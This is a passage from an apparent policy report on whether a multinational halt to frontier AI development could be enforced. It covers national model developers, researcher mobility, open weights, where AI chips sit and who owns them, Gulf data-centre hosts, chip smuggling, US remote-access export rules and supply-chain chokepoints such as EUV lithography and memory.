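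Israel and Japan have strong researchers but no developer close to Mistral's scale. Israel's AI21 Labs trains its own Jamba models. In Japan, former Google researchers founded Sakana AI, which became known for combining existing models rather than training very large ones. That approach depends on other developers publishing good models.

All seven countries buy their advanced chips mainly from American companies. Only France and South Korea have a recent, domestically owned model that scores anywhere near the leading Chinese open-weight models on independent tests.

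### Could they do it together?

In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy specialists proposed that such countries should build frontier AI jointly. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several members of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, call the countries "bridge powers": states with considerable talent, data and computing infrastructure that are each too small to sustain frontier development alone. (The first author is Adrien Abecassis, not the David Abecassis who worked with Scher.)

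The blueprint's economic argument is that countries can save money by training a model together. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries that share one pay a tenth each. The cost of using it grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Separate national champions such as Mistral each pay the full training cost for every model, and the blueprint predicts that they will stay behind the frontier.

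Their chart puts the computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. By the formula used earlier, that is almost exactly enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in one year. But the machines are spread across many sites, and some belong to public research centres with other users. Each of Europe's planned "gigafactories" is supposed to hold over 100,000 advanced chips by 2027, and a single one could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in ten months.

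A halt would also make the bridge powers' task cheaper than the blueprint assumes, because the cost of matching the leaders would stop rising. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, nearly doubling each year. South Korea's $3.5 billion, together with the private money companies must contribute to match it, would exceed the projected cost of a leading cluster in 2026.

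But those projections may be far too low. The paper puts the cost of a leading training run at $1.1 billion in 2026 and notes that Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion.

The plan's weakest point for this purpose is its dependence on American chips. According to its footnotes, sufficient computing power means American-made chips in practice, and the plan assumes continued access to them. That assumption was made for a partnership competing with the United States, which may well keep selling chips to a competitor. But if the United States had halted its own companies, it would have strong reason to stop selling, and the partnership would have to work with the chips it already owned.

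It would also have to agree on what to build. The paper cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents but acknowledges that slow, consensus-based decisions have hampered some earlier projects. South Korea changed course within 18 months with only one government involved.

### Eighty-seven of the top hundred researchers

Abecassis and colleagues argue that bridge powers could also recruit the researchers they need. They write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in a country other than the United States and China. Bridge powers might "call home" a large share of them by offering good salaries, enough computing power and an attractive purpose.

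The 87 include people who either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. A French researcher who has spent 20 years in California counts, and so does an American who works in Toronto. The figure isn't split into separate totals for origin and workplace, so most of the 87 could live in the United States.

The list is also only a rough guide to who can build a frontier model. It contains the 100 most-cited people on Google Scholar whose profiles carry the label "machine learning". Lifetime citations favour senior academics with long publication records, and researchers choose their own labels. An engineer who knows how to keep 50,000 chips running through a three-month training job may have published very little, and companies that employ such engineers have good reasons to limit what they publish.

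The Korean contest was a small test of calling researchers home. The state offered each of the five original teams about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, and Kan and colleagues found that only one, Upstage, accepted. The sum is small by the standards of the field, so a rich multinational project might do better.

To recruit researchers today, a bridge power has to compete with American labs that offer high pay and the largest clusters. After a halt, those labs could no longer offer frontier work, and a researcher who wanted to continue it would have to go elsewhere. The 87 would then matter more as a rough count of people with ties abroad. The United States has a much weaker legal claim on a Korean or French citizen who goes home than on its own citizens.

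These researchers would take knowledge with them. According to the blueprint, frontier developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets rather than patents. Outsiders can't look up those secrets in a journal, but they can hire someone who remembers which approaches failed. A few dozen people might be enough to pass on much of this knowledge. Motif's team of 30 shows how much a small group can do with mostly public methods.

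A participating state could restrict what researchers do, keep track of the most experienced ones and pay them well for permitted work such as safety research. Stopping researchers from leaving the country would be much harder for a democracy, though probably easier for China.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Published weights, the parameter values that make up a finished model, would help an outsider even if nobody moved. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, study it and train it further, and no later agreement can delete the copies on private machines. Licences would do little to prevent this. Mistral requires a separate contract from companies that sell Large 4 as a service, but that wouldn't deter a government that has decided to ignore a halt.

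When a halt began, every outsider would already have access to the best open-weight model released before it. In late October 2026, that model scored 32 on the index, compared with 58 for the best closed model. If the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro publishes its weights as expected, the starting point will rise to 46. An outsider would need far less compute to reach that score than the original training took.

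A developer that had downloaded a Chinese model could improve it with additional reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Mistral spent about three weeks on this between the preview of Large 4 and its full release, and the model's score on a test of work in a computer terminal rose from 28% to 41%. Another developer attempting the same might lack Mistral's experience.

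Some published models are also small enough to run almost anywhere. Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the version of the index used at the time, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. A model of Qwen's size fits on a single advanced chip, so even a poorly equipped outsider could use many copies to write code, test ideas or produce training data.

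South Korea has so far refused this shortcut. Its contest required teams to train every component themselves, and the government disqualified Naver for using Alibaba's modules for processing images and sound. The results therefore show what South Korea can do largely from scratch. If the government wanted faster progress, it could drop the rule, and its companies would immediately start from a higher level.

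The best American models remain closed, however, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to push against publication as open models become dangerous. If the agencies succeed before a halt, other countries will start further behind the frontier.

### Without a leader to follow

South Korea and France have advanced quickly partly because others had already shown which results were possible and roughly how large a model each one took. If the United States and China stopped, they would have no new examples to follow and would have to learn from their own failed attempts.

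The simplified version of Gan's diffusion model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the table, the third country is a follower that kept pace with the leader until the halt, and its own research then continues at a constant speed. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model. The last column shows the extreme case, in which the halt also ends all copying.

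| Own research speed (leader = 1) | Share of the leader's compute | From 9 months behind | From 12 months | From 18 months | From 12 months, with nothing to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 4.7 years | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |

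"A couple of years" is a reasonable middle estimate for a country that is 12 months behind and has 4% of the leader's compute. In the blueprint's chart, the G7 countries outside the United States had about 7% of the American total, so together they might need a little less time. A single company with 1% of the leader's compute would need more than two and a half years, and longer if it had been falling further behind before the halt, as Mistral has.

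The last column overstates what the two leaders could achieve by guarding their secrets, because published weights and papers would remain available. But it shows why those weights and papers matter, since the difference between copying freely and copying nothing is three years for a country with 4% of the leader's compute.

Reaching the old frontier would not produce superintelligence either. From there, an outsider with a research speed of 0.2 would need five years to make the progress that the United States would have made in one. New chips, a better method, or AI models that do much of the research themselves could shorten this. The blueprint is hopeful about new methods and cites DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier with less money, but neither has yet shown that it can lead rather than follow.

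These countries also may not want to lead. South Korea's first project aims for at least 95% of the leading models' performance (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*), and its new one aims to compete with Chinese open-weight models. If the United States and China stopped, a project with such a target could meet it and stop too.

Much of the motive for building models in France and South Korea is fear of losing access to foreign ones. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, links Seoul's effort to this fear, and Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral sells to businesses that share it. A halt that kept existing models available to everyone, as Scher and colleagues intend in their draft, would ease some of that fear. If the United States and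 China kept their best models to themselves, France and South Korea would have a strong reason to continue building their own.

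## Where AI chips are installed, and the Gulf states as new hosts

A country that builds no AI models can still matter to a slowdown, because foreign developers can train models on chips it hosts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

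Epoch AI estimates these shares from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, so most of them later cross a border where officials record their value and destination. By this method, the American share is still growing, and it reached 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but much less of the computing power, because export controls keep the fastest chips out and Chinese companies depend on slower ones.

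Older estimates also put about three quarters of the total in the United States. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter based on earlier Epoch AI data, gave the United States 75%, China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and everyone else 5%. Those shares came from lists of known computing clusters. The study behind the lists, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once strong in scientific supercomputing, now play a marginal role in AI.

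A list of clusters misses those whose owners don't disclose them, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds. Customs records can include chips bought by secretive owners, but they miss chips that smugglers declare as something else. The two methods agree on the American share, which makes that estimate fairly reliable. Their agreement on China is weaker evidence, because both would undercount its chips. Some rankings are unusable, such as TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which credits the United States alone with 39.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about twice Epoch AI's later estimate for the whole world, presumably because the ranking counts unbuilt clusters.

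The United States and China together cover 82% of the total. The number of additional countries needed to reach 90%, 95% or 99% depends on how the other 18% is spread. The table illustrates this with hypothetical shares. The country in third place has an assumed share, and each later country's share is a fixed fraction of the one before it.

| Share of the third-ranked country | Countries needed for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
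|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 3% | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 2% | 7 | 13 | 27 |

About six countries would probably be enough to cover 90% of installed AI chips. Covering 99% instead of 95% would take roughly twice as many countries, and would still leave some out, since at least 33 countries have AI chips in public cloud regions.

### What the last one per cent could train

The world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A slowdown that covered 99% of that computing power would still leave out the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, which could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40% use. That is two and a half times the highest of the four limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and enough to train Mistral's Large 4 about 125 times.

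It is more useful to start from the limit and ask how many chips a single outsider may have.

| Training compute that must stay out of reach for a year | Most H100-equivalents one outsider may have | Share of the May 2026 world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.004% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.0004% |

Any promise to cover a fixed percentage of the world's AI chips also becomes weaker as more are installed. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 80,000 H100-equivalents, which are 0.4% of the stock today, would be 0.12% after a year and under 0.04% after two. A rule that left 0.4% uncovered would therefore leave out more than ten times as many chips after two years as it does today.

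Growth may be slowing a little. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and growth in the total must eventually slow to the same rate. Depending on which rate applies, the world total has grown from 20 million H100-equivalents in May to between 34 and 40 million in December, and one per cent of it is now 340,000 to 400,000.

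The rising American share is not very reassuring, because other countries can receive more new computing power even as their share of it falls. If the share going to countries other than the United States and China fell from 18% to 12% within a year while total sales grew 2.5-fold, those countries would still receive about 1.7 times as much as the year before.

But the uncovered chips would usually be spread across several places. If 20 countries each had 10,000 of the 200,000, each would need at least eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. They could pool their machines, but chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, which is much harder between continents than inside one building. Most of the chips also serve paying customers, whom a government would have to cut off first. Dispersal therefore helps protect a slowdown with a high limit, but it gives almost no protection if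 the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, because each of the 20 countries could reach that in three days.

### Location, ownership and use

A chip can be installed in one country, belong to a company from a second and run programs for a customer in a third. A government often has leverage over only the location, the owner or the customer. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the AI supply chain positions held by companies based in a country with those located on its territory, across 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, and Vietnam hosts four. According to the report, neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

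Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated than their location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, less than that of any top American cloud company.

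China's share of the world's AI hardware is 5% by ownership and 10% by location. Smuggled chips could explain part of the difference. If they make up a third of China's computing power, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, adding them would raise the ownership share to about 7.5%. Measured in gigawatts, China's share is about 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, since less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work. By number of chips, it is 18%.

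The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. Companies can also rent chips in other countries, so a company in Shanghai can train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing any chips.

Until November 2026, American export law allowed this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. As a result, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

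A slowdown can be easier to enforce when a chip's location, owner and user fall under different governments. The host can send inspectors, the owner's government can give the company orders, and the user's government can forbid its developers to train abroad. Any one of them can stop a rented data centre from being used to get around the limit, provided it takes part in the slowdown and can enforce it. The number of countries that have to join is therefore smaller than the number that host chips.

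### When a host is a risk of its own

How far an American order reaches into a foreign data centre depends on who owns and runs the chips.

| Chips in the host state | What Washington can do | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An American company owns and uses them | Order the company to stop | Seize the site |
| An American company rents them to others | Order the company to drop a customer | Seize the site, or press the company to keep the customer |
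| A local company bought them under an American licence | Withhold further chips, parts and support | Carry on with the chips it has |
| A local company got them through smugglers or from China | Very little | Carry on |

Seizure is a poor way for a host country to obtain a training cluster. An operator with some warning can erase its software and lock its accounts. The host then needs engineers who can get tens of thousands of chips working together again, and spare parts from suppliers that may no longer sell to it. Everyone would also know about the seizure, so it is poorly suited to a secret project, though that would not stop a government willing to act openly.

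The threat of losing future chips is the main deterrent to a host country breaking the agreement. The world's stock of AI chips roughly triples each year, so a country cut off today quickly falls behind. If a halt also stopped the sale of new AI chips, the threat would lose most of its force, because no country would be getting new chips anyway.

A country that hosts American-owned chips is an independent risk only if it has enough of them, can find people to run them and is willing to fall out with the United States by seizing them. Few governments meet all three conditions today. A country whose own companies own the chips can refuse to stop without seizing anything.

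### Capacity and ownership in the Gulf

Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy, and they can use all three quickly. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build data centres. In the paper's economic model, speed matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double the American price for power if it can open a year earlier.

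Europe 2031, a forecasting project, lists the gigawatt-scale plans announced outside the United States, China and Europe. The last column converts their power to H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each, the power draw that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

| Country | Announced capacity | As a share of the May 2026 world stock |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 25% |
| India | 5 GW | 25% |
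| South Korea | 4 GW | 20% |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | 18% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | 18% |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 13% |

The conversion is conservative because newer chips do more work per watt. An 80-megawatt site, less than a fiftieth of the planned Emirati capacity, would be enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. But the announced projects may not all be built. Europe 2031 notes that such projects may be more likely to fail than those in the United States or Europe, and Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment. Qatar has no project on the list.

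The computing capacity already installed or licensed is much smaller. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates and American licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100s. The chips belong to an American company, so an American halt would cover them from the first day.

Chips that Gulf companies own are a more serious concern. Also in November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. At about 2.5 H100s per chip, each company could have up to 87,500 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than the 80,000 needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and more than the bridge-power blueprint counted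 in all the G7 countries outside the United States.

Some projects mix the two kinds of ownership. G42 is building the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate its first gigawatt. The US government could order the two American companies to stop training there, but the buildings, power supply and security guards would remain Emirati.

In November 2026, a new US rule tightened export conditions by restoring the formal licence requirement for three groups of countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One group includes the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The US government can therefore decide on each large shipment and attach conditions to it. So far, the conditions have concerned China and not the pace of AI development.

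### The gaps that remain in the Gulf

*The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026), a Washington Institute article by the Gulf specialist Elizabeth Dent, argues that the new rule leaves significant loopholes in the Gulf. Chinese organisations could gain access as customers of a cloud service, through a contractor, or through Chinese hardware or software that connects to American systems. None of these routes requires a Chinese company to own a restricted chip, and the Gulf partner may not know about the access.

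Dent's main example is G42, which publicly renounced its links to China after the Biden administration called it a security risk. Dent argues that outsiders need to be able to check the company's operations, ownership and partnerships, because such a statement is not evidence. Saudi Arabia wants control over every layer of its AI industry, from chips to applications, and continues to work with both American and Chinese technology companies. As it gains that control, the US government has to rely more on Saudi assurances.

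These are possible risks, and they concern China. If China had joined a slowdown, its government's rules would bind a Chinese customer in an Emirati data centre, and much of Dent's concern would become whether Beijing enforced those rules abroad. The larger problem would then be the Gulf's own companies and any customers they accepted from other countries outside the slowdown.

The same gaps would still matter in that situation, though. An inspector who cannot tell whether a tenant is secretly Chinese also cannot tell whether it is training a frontier model. A cloud operator usually sees how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but often not what the customer runs on them.

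Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia has the researchers to reach the frontier quickly, although the Emirates has developed the Falcon models. But both could offer high salaries and a finished cluster to researchers who lost their frontier work in an American halt. France or South Korea could attract some of the same people but would have fewer chips for them to use. If the licensed chip purchases go through, the two Gulf states are probably the first hosts that planners should worry about after the United States and China.

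Both are also unusually open to American pressure because they depend on the United States for chips and, to a large extent, for military protection. The Emirates and Qatar have just moved closer to Washington by signing the San Francisco Declaration, part of the American-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), the declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies need protection and proposes five working groups. It contains nothing that would stop a training run. The United States could stop training runs on chips that have yet to arrive by adding a condition to their export licences, whether or not the Gulf states joined a slowdown.

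### Malaysia and India

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Much of the money is foreign. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology giants spending billions on huge sites in Malaysia, which strain local resources and test the limits of American chip restrictions.

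The Chinese sites exposed a gap in those restrictions. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of licences for AI chips worldwide. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia may then have bought advanced Nvidia chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. BIS said this requirement had existed since 2023, but if so, it had done little to make companies aware of it in the year before the guidance.

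Malaysia's government has shown no wish to resist Washington over chips, and in November 2026 it told data centres to comply with the American rules. That makes Malaysia a different kind of host from the Gulf states. Its main weakness is that foreign companies use its territory, often before officials can check them. A slowdown would benefit more from Malaysian inspectors and access to company records than from a Malaysian promise not to build superintelligence.

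India has announced as much capacity as the Emirates and has far more engineers. It also has a record of staying out of agreements that allow some countries to have a technology and forbid it to others, which is why it never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could object in the same way to a slowdown designed by the United States and China, particularly one that froze their lead. If India's projects are finished and Indian companies own a large part of them, a slowdown will have more need of India than of Malaysia, but India will be harder to persuade to join.

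### Smuggling through third countries

Some chips are also sent on to China after they reach a host country. A trader sets up a company in a country that can import chips freely, orders servers, and ships the servers to China under a false description or through several more companies. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power.

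The range is wide because nobody sees the whole trade. Epoch AI combined evidence of diversion, in which chips leave the legal supply chain, with evidence of resale inside China, where journalists have interviewed sellers, seen contracts and photographed the goods. The sellers range from a college student with six A100s to a trader with 4,800 H100-equivalents. The same chip can appear in both kinds of evidence, so adding them together would count some chips twice.

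Trade statistics offer an independent check, because the exporting and importing countries each record every legal shipment. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The 4,800 H100-equivalents above sold for about $40,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 64,000 to 80,000 of them.

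A sixfold difference in a product under export control is suspicious, although such gaps can have innocent causes. Goods shipped through a third port may appear under different countries in the two sets of records, and customs officers may classify the same machine differently.

Even the lowest estimate for China is more than three times the 80,000 H100-equivalents that an outsider would need to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Few other countries could repeat this, because China has a large domestic market for the chips and an electronics trade with contacts across Asia. Smugglers also depend on a steady flow of new chips, from which a few thousand can disappear unnoticed. If a slowdown stopped new sales, smugglers would have to take machines out of working data centres, where operators would notice the loss.

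### The Nvidia affair and the rule that followed

AI chips in third countries became a political scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after press reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. American intelligence reportedly suspects the former executive of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies (Grantham-Philips, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). AP could not independently confirm the reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026).

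McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Megaspeed has responded that it takes its duties under American export law "extremely seriously". Remote access through a third country was not in itself illegal at the time, so the suspicion alone doesn't show that the company broke the law. The case does suggest how a Chinese developer could use large numbers of chips without anyone smuggling them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out such rented computing, so they understate how much computing power Chinese developers could use.

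The government's first policy response came within days, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). The Commerce Department had been preparing a rule on remote access for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. The rule took effect on 19 November.

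Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days but would need more than a century to reach 10²⁷.

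A threshold suited to keeping China away from the frontier would therefore be about ten times too high for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The rule adds up chips across sites that a network joins into one system, but a customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. Chips split up this way would be awkward to use for one large training run but would work well for the many small experiments that precede it.

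Morrison Foerster describes several other provisions that show how far American law can reach into a host state:

- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.
- The rule also covers a later change of use. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it transfers them to a large Chinese one.
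- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The exemption for American companies follows the same reasoning as the table of hosts above. The US government is confident that it can control an American operator in Kuala Lumpur, but it wants a separate check on all other operators. India is not among the five added countries.

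This rule would need only two changes to be usable for a slowdown. It would have to cover any customer that trains above the threshold, instead of customers from particular countries, and the threshold would have to be lower. A January 2026 licensing rule in the Federal Register is already a step in that direction. It requires companies that want to sell certain AI chips to China to ensure that the buyer screens remote users, and to name any remote users from eight countries and territories.

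Enforcement would be the harder part. The new rule depends on what the seller knows, so a front company that conceals its parent can evade it until someone investigates. The main penalty for data centres that already have their chips is losing access to later ones. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. The rule that tightened control over hardware also formally removed the Biden-era export classification for the weights of advanced models, which are much easier to send abroad than chips.

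## Which countries control the making of AI chips

No country can yet make an advanced AI chip entirely by itself. If the participants stop selling chips to an outsider that has too few, it has to make its own. A few supplier countries can then decide whether it succeeds.

### The making of one chip

Nvidia's B300 is one of the main AI chips on sale in 2026. It has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of memory. Nvidia designs it in California, mostly with software from two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips this year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Google, another large chip designer, is also American. Broadcom, which helps Google turn its designs into chips, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

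Nvidia sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints it onto discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inside each machine, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin, which give off the ultraviolet light. Mirrors from Zeiss, also German, focus the light on the wafer. ASML builds the light source in San Diego, so the United States also has some control over the machine.

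Japanese companies dominate several less well-known steps. Before each exposure, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive liquid, and Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of these coating machines. Other Japanese firms make most of the advanced types of this liquid and more than half of the world's silicon wafers. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make many of the machines that add, etch and inspect the chip's layers.

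Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Besides Taiwan's TSMC, only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States have comparable factories. TSMC is also building in Arizona, but only one of its six planned factories there was running in May.

The memory comes mainly from South Korea. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked so that they can supply data as fast as the logic dies need it. SK Hynix and Samsung had about four-fifths of the market in 2025, and the American company Micron had nearly all the rest. TSMC then mounts the logic dies and the memory side by side on a base of fine wiring, mostly in Taiwan.

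| Step | Largest suppliers | States whose companies can do it to the current standard | What China could do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei's newest chip has about half the speed of an H100 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands, with German and American parts | A prototype that has made no chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC |
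| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Enough for about 240,000 chips a year |

### One closed step is enough

A country outside the slowdown needs every one of these steps to make its own chips, so the participants can stop it by blocking just one. Blocking a step requires every country that can supply it to refuse. The number of countries needed to keep outsiders from making chips is therefore the number that can supply the step with the fewest supplier countries.

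The Netherlands alone can stop a country outside the agreement from buying EUV lithography machines by refusing an export licence, because the Dutch company ASML is the only seller. Germany and the United States could probably also stop a sale that the Netherlands allowed, because ASML cannot build the machines without parts from both countries.

South Korea and the United States would both have to refuse to sell memory to cut off a country outside the agreement. If only South Korea refused, Micron could supply that country alone, since a small part of its output would be enough for a single large training cluster. South Korean firms could likewise supply it if only the United States refused. This makes memory a weaker chokepoint than EUV lithography, but it is a useful second one because a country that obtained a lithography machine would still need memory.

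The table shows how much closing a second step helps. It assumes, for illustration, that each state has an 80% chance of keeping its controls in place for ten years, whatever the others do.

| Step the participants try to close | States that can supply it | Chance that at least one step stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | South Korea, United States | 64% |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | 80% |
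| Both | Netherlands, South Korea, United States | 93% |
| Both, once China can also supply both | The same three and China | 74% |

Success is more likely with more steps and fewer suppliers at each step. In the last row, China could reopen both steps on its own, so the arrangement can be no more reliable than China.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, argues that a halt would not need every country to join, because the supply chain is so narrow. It thinks that no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and its close allies all took part. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly argues that fewer parties need to agree to inspections when production is so concentrated.

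A developer can also train a large model on chips that are not state-of-the-art. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, without EUV machines. It used immersion lithography, an older method that prints with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. The A100 is about a third as fast as the H100, so matching 80,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, would take about 250,000 A100s. ASML sells most of the world's immersion machines, but the Japanese company Nikon also makes them. To keep outsiders from making any useful AI chips, participants therefore need both the Netherlands and Japan.

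They would also have to keep nearly all of the equipment away from outsiders, because a small factory would be enough. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the speed of an H100 and contains two dies of roughly 400 square millimetres. An outsider would need 160,000 similar chips to match 80,000 H100s. About 150 such dies fit on a wafer, so if only a third of them worked, the outsider would need about 6,400 wafers, which a large factory processes in a few days.

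### Concentrated supplies that are not chokepoints

A country can dominate the market for a material used in chipmaking without being able to stop other countries from making AI chips. Chinese companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The Stimson Center reports that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, yet Taiwan's output of AI chips kept growing. Qatar produces 34% of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and had to halt production during the war in Iran this year. Epoch AI still expects Nvidia to sell about 30% more chips than in 2025.

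Manufacturers that lose their supply of a metal can use stockpiles, recycle, or pay another seller more. They can't replace an EUV machine in these ways, because there is no other seller and a factory that has never had one has nothing to recycle. A long and complete embargo on a metal might be more damaging than past cases suggest, but Japan's experience with rare earths shows that buyers can adapt, though Japan took about 15 years to build a supply chain without China.

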